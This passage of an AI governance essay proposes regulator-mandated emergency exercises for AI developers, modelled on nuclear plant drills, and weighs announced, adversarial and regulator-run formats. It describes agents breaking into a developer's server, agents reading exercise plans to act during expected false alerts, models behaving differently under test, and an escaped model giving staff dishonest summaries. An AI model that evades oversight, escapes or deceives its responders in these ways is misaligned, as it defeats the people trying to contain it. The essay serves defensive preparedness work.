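Critics of the comparison often argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. According to Hatz, they also object that software is hard to detect, that private organizations do much of the research, that people disagree about the risks, and that the technology develops quickly and unpredictably.

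The first three objections matter more for arms control than for exercises. An inspector can watch how a known company responds to an alert without having to find a hidden model, and private companies run most US nuclear plants too. Hatz also argues that differences can make a comparison more useful by showing which policies would fail. Rapid change and disagreement about risks are harder to dismiss, because they affect how long an exercise's result stays valid and what the exercise should contain.

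AI has no agreed worst case equivalent to the nuclear design-basis threat. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) considers plausible accidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, and notes that much of the debate concerns extremes such as human extinction. This range makes it hard for a regulator to choose an incident for an exercise, since it would learn little if a developer passed a mild one or failed an unstoppable one. The regulator could avoid the choice by grading decisions and times, as evaluators do in biennial exercises, and by varying the severity. The results would then show how well people responded, but not whether their response would have been enough.

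A two-year exercise cycle is too slow for AI developers because their systems change within months. OpenAI has changed both its rules and its tools for stopping models since the July break-in, so an exercise in June 2026 would have been poor evidence of how the company would respond at the end of the year. A regulator could instead require short drills every quarter, and an evaluated exercise whenever a developer replaced its stopping system or gave agents much wider access. The developer would usually be the first to know about such a change, so the regulator would have to rely on the developer to report it or to give inspectors regular access.

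Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, and recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental losses of control. He compares these to a reactor's SCRAM system, which shuts the reactor down rapidly in an emergency. Nuclear plants with automatic shutdown still hold exercises because people have to classify the event, find out what failed and warn others. An AI exercise could include a working circuit-breaker in some years and a broken one in others.

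**AI developers have no fixed surrounding area.** A developer cannot know in advance whom its agents might attack, though exercises can at least simulate an attack on a different victim each time. The forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* adds that investigators may struggle to trace an incident to an AI system. A developer does know which customers would lose service if it shut a model down. In the talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, researcher Tegan Maharaj doubts that off switches will work in practice unless people have backups, because shutting down would cost too much. Customers such as hospitals could therefore take part in exercises by showing that they can work for a day without the model.

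**AI systems that read the plan.** Unlike a reactor, an AI agent might read the scenario for an exercise. In July, OpenAI's agents gained access to an internal server, and agents with similar access could find an exercise plan stored there. If they learned when staff expected false alerts, they could act then. Somani and colleagues also warn that models may behave differently when developers test them. Planners should keep the scenario on paper or on machines that no agent can access. The developer would also need separate staff to watch for real incidents during the exercise, as a plant under mock attack keeps a normal guard force on duty.

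Staff responding to an incident may ask an AI model to search logs or suggest the next step, but its safety guardrails may block the work, as Hugging Face found in July. It could be worse if the assistant were a copy of the model that had escaped, because staff could not be sure that its summary was honest. In some exercises, controllers should take the assistant away or supply a misleading summary, to see whether staff check the original logs. This would slow the response and lower the scores, but it would show how much staff depend on the assistant.

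Even a well-designed duty could turn into a formality. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. As a warning, it also cites research that found Japan's system before the Fukushima accident encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts while companies followed formal procedures.

### Choosing the form of the exercise

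A regulator that wanted to require AI developers to hold emergency exercises would face four main choices. The benefits and drawbacks in the table are inferences from the nuclear record and OpenAI's incidents.

| Option | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Officials and other companies can attend. | Staff prepare, so arrival times mean little. |
| Unannounced | It tests whoever is on call. | Staff may halt real work or alarm another company. |
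| Scripted | Developers face similar tests, which makes scores easier to compare. | Staff can learn the pattern. |
| Adversarial | Attackers exploit mistakes as they happen. | The result depends on the attackers' skill, and AI attackers might escape. |
| Run by the regulator | The developer cannot choose an easy test. | The regulator needs expertise and access to secrets. |
| Run by the developer | People who know the system can hold exercises often. | They can leave out the weaknesses that they know about. |
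| Public grades | Customers and lawmakers can put pressure on a poor performer. | Developers may practise for the grade or hide mistakes. |
| Confidential grades | Staff can be more open. | Outsiders cannot tell whether anything improved. |

Unannounced exercises are much more practical for an AI developer than for a county that relies on volunteers. A simulated alert at night might involve five people for an hour. The main danger is that after too many simulated alerts, staff will assume that a real one is another test. A regulator could limit these exercises to a few each year and have a controller tell staff that the alert is simulated before anyone contacts an outside company. Joint exercises with governments would still have to be scheduled in advance.

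AI developers can also use their own models as the attackers in adversarial exercises, as OpenAI already does in its containment tests. Adding human responders would show how staff cope with an opponent that adapts. But the July break-in began with agents in a hacking evaluation, so an exercise that relied on real agents could cause the emergency it was meant to simulate. Scripted log entries are safer for routine exercises. Occasional larger exercises could use human attackers working on a copy of the network.

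The Department of Energy's method, in which outside assessors choose from a site's own catalogue of scenarios, is a workable compromise on who runs the exercise. An AI catalogue could draw on STPA, a method for working out how a system's controls could fail. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes that developers share the resulting scenarios with governments for use in tabletop exercises. The regulator would need to add its own scenarios, since a developer could leave out the one it feared most. Both sides would also have to protect the catalogue from leaks.

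Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold grades than to withhold methods. A report that staff took 22 minutes to classify an incident reveals almost nothing about how a model works. A description of how agents got past a barrier could help an attacker, so the regulator could withhold it at least until the developer had fixed the fault. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt from freedom of information laws all nonpublic information that developers submit under it. If Congress added exercises to the bill without changing that clause, the public might not be able to obtain even the classification times a developer submitted.

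Developers would also need common time limits for their published scores to be comparable. If each developer set its own, one that allowed 60 minutes to halt its agents could score 95 percent and still respond more slowly than one that scored 80 percent with a 15-minute limit.
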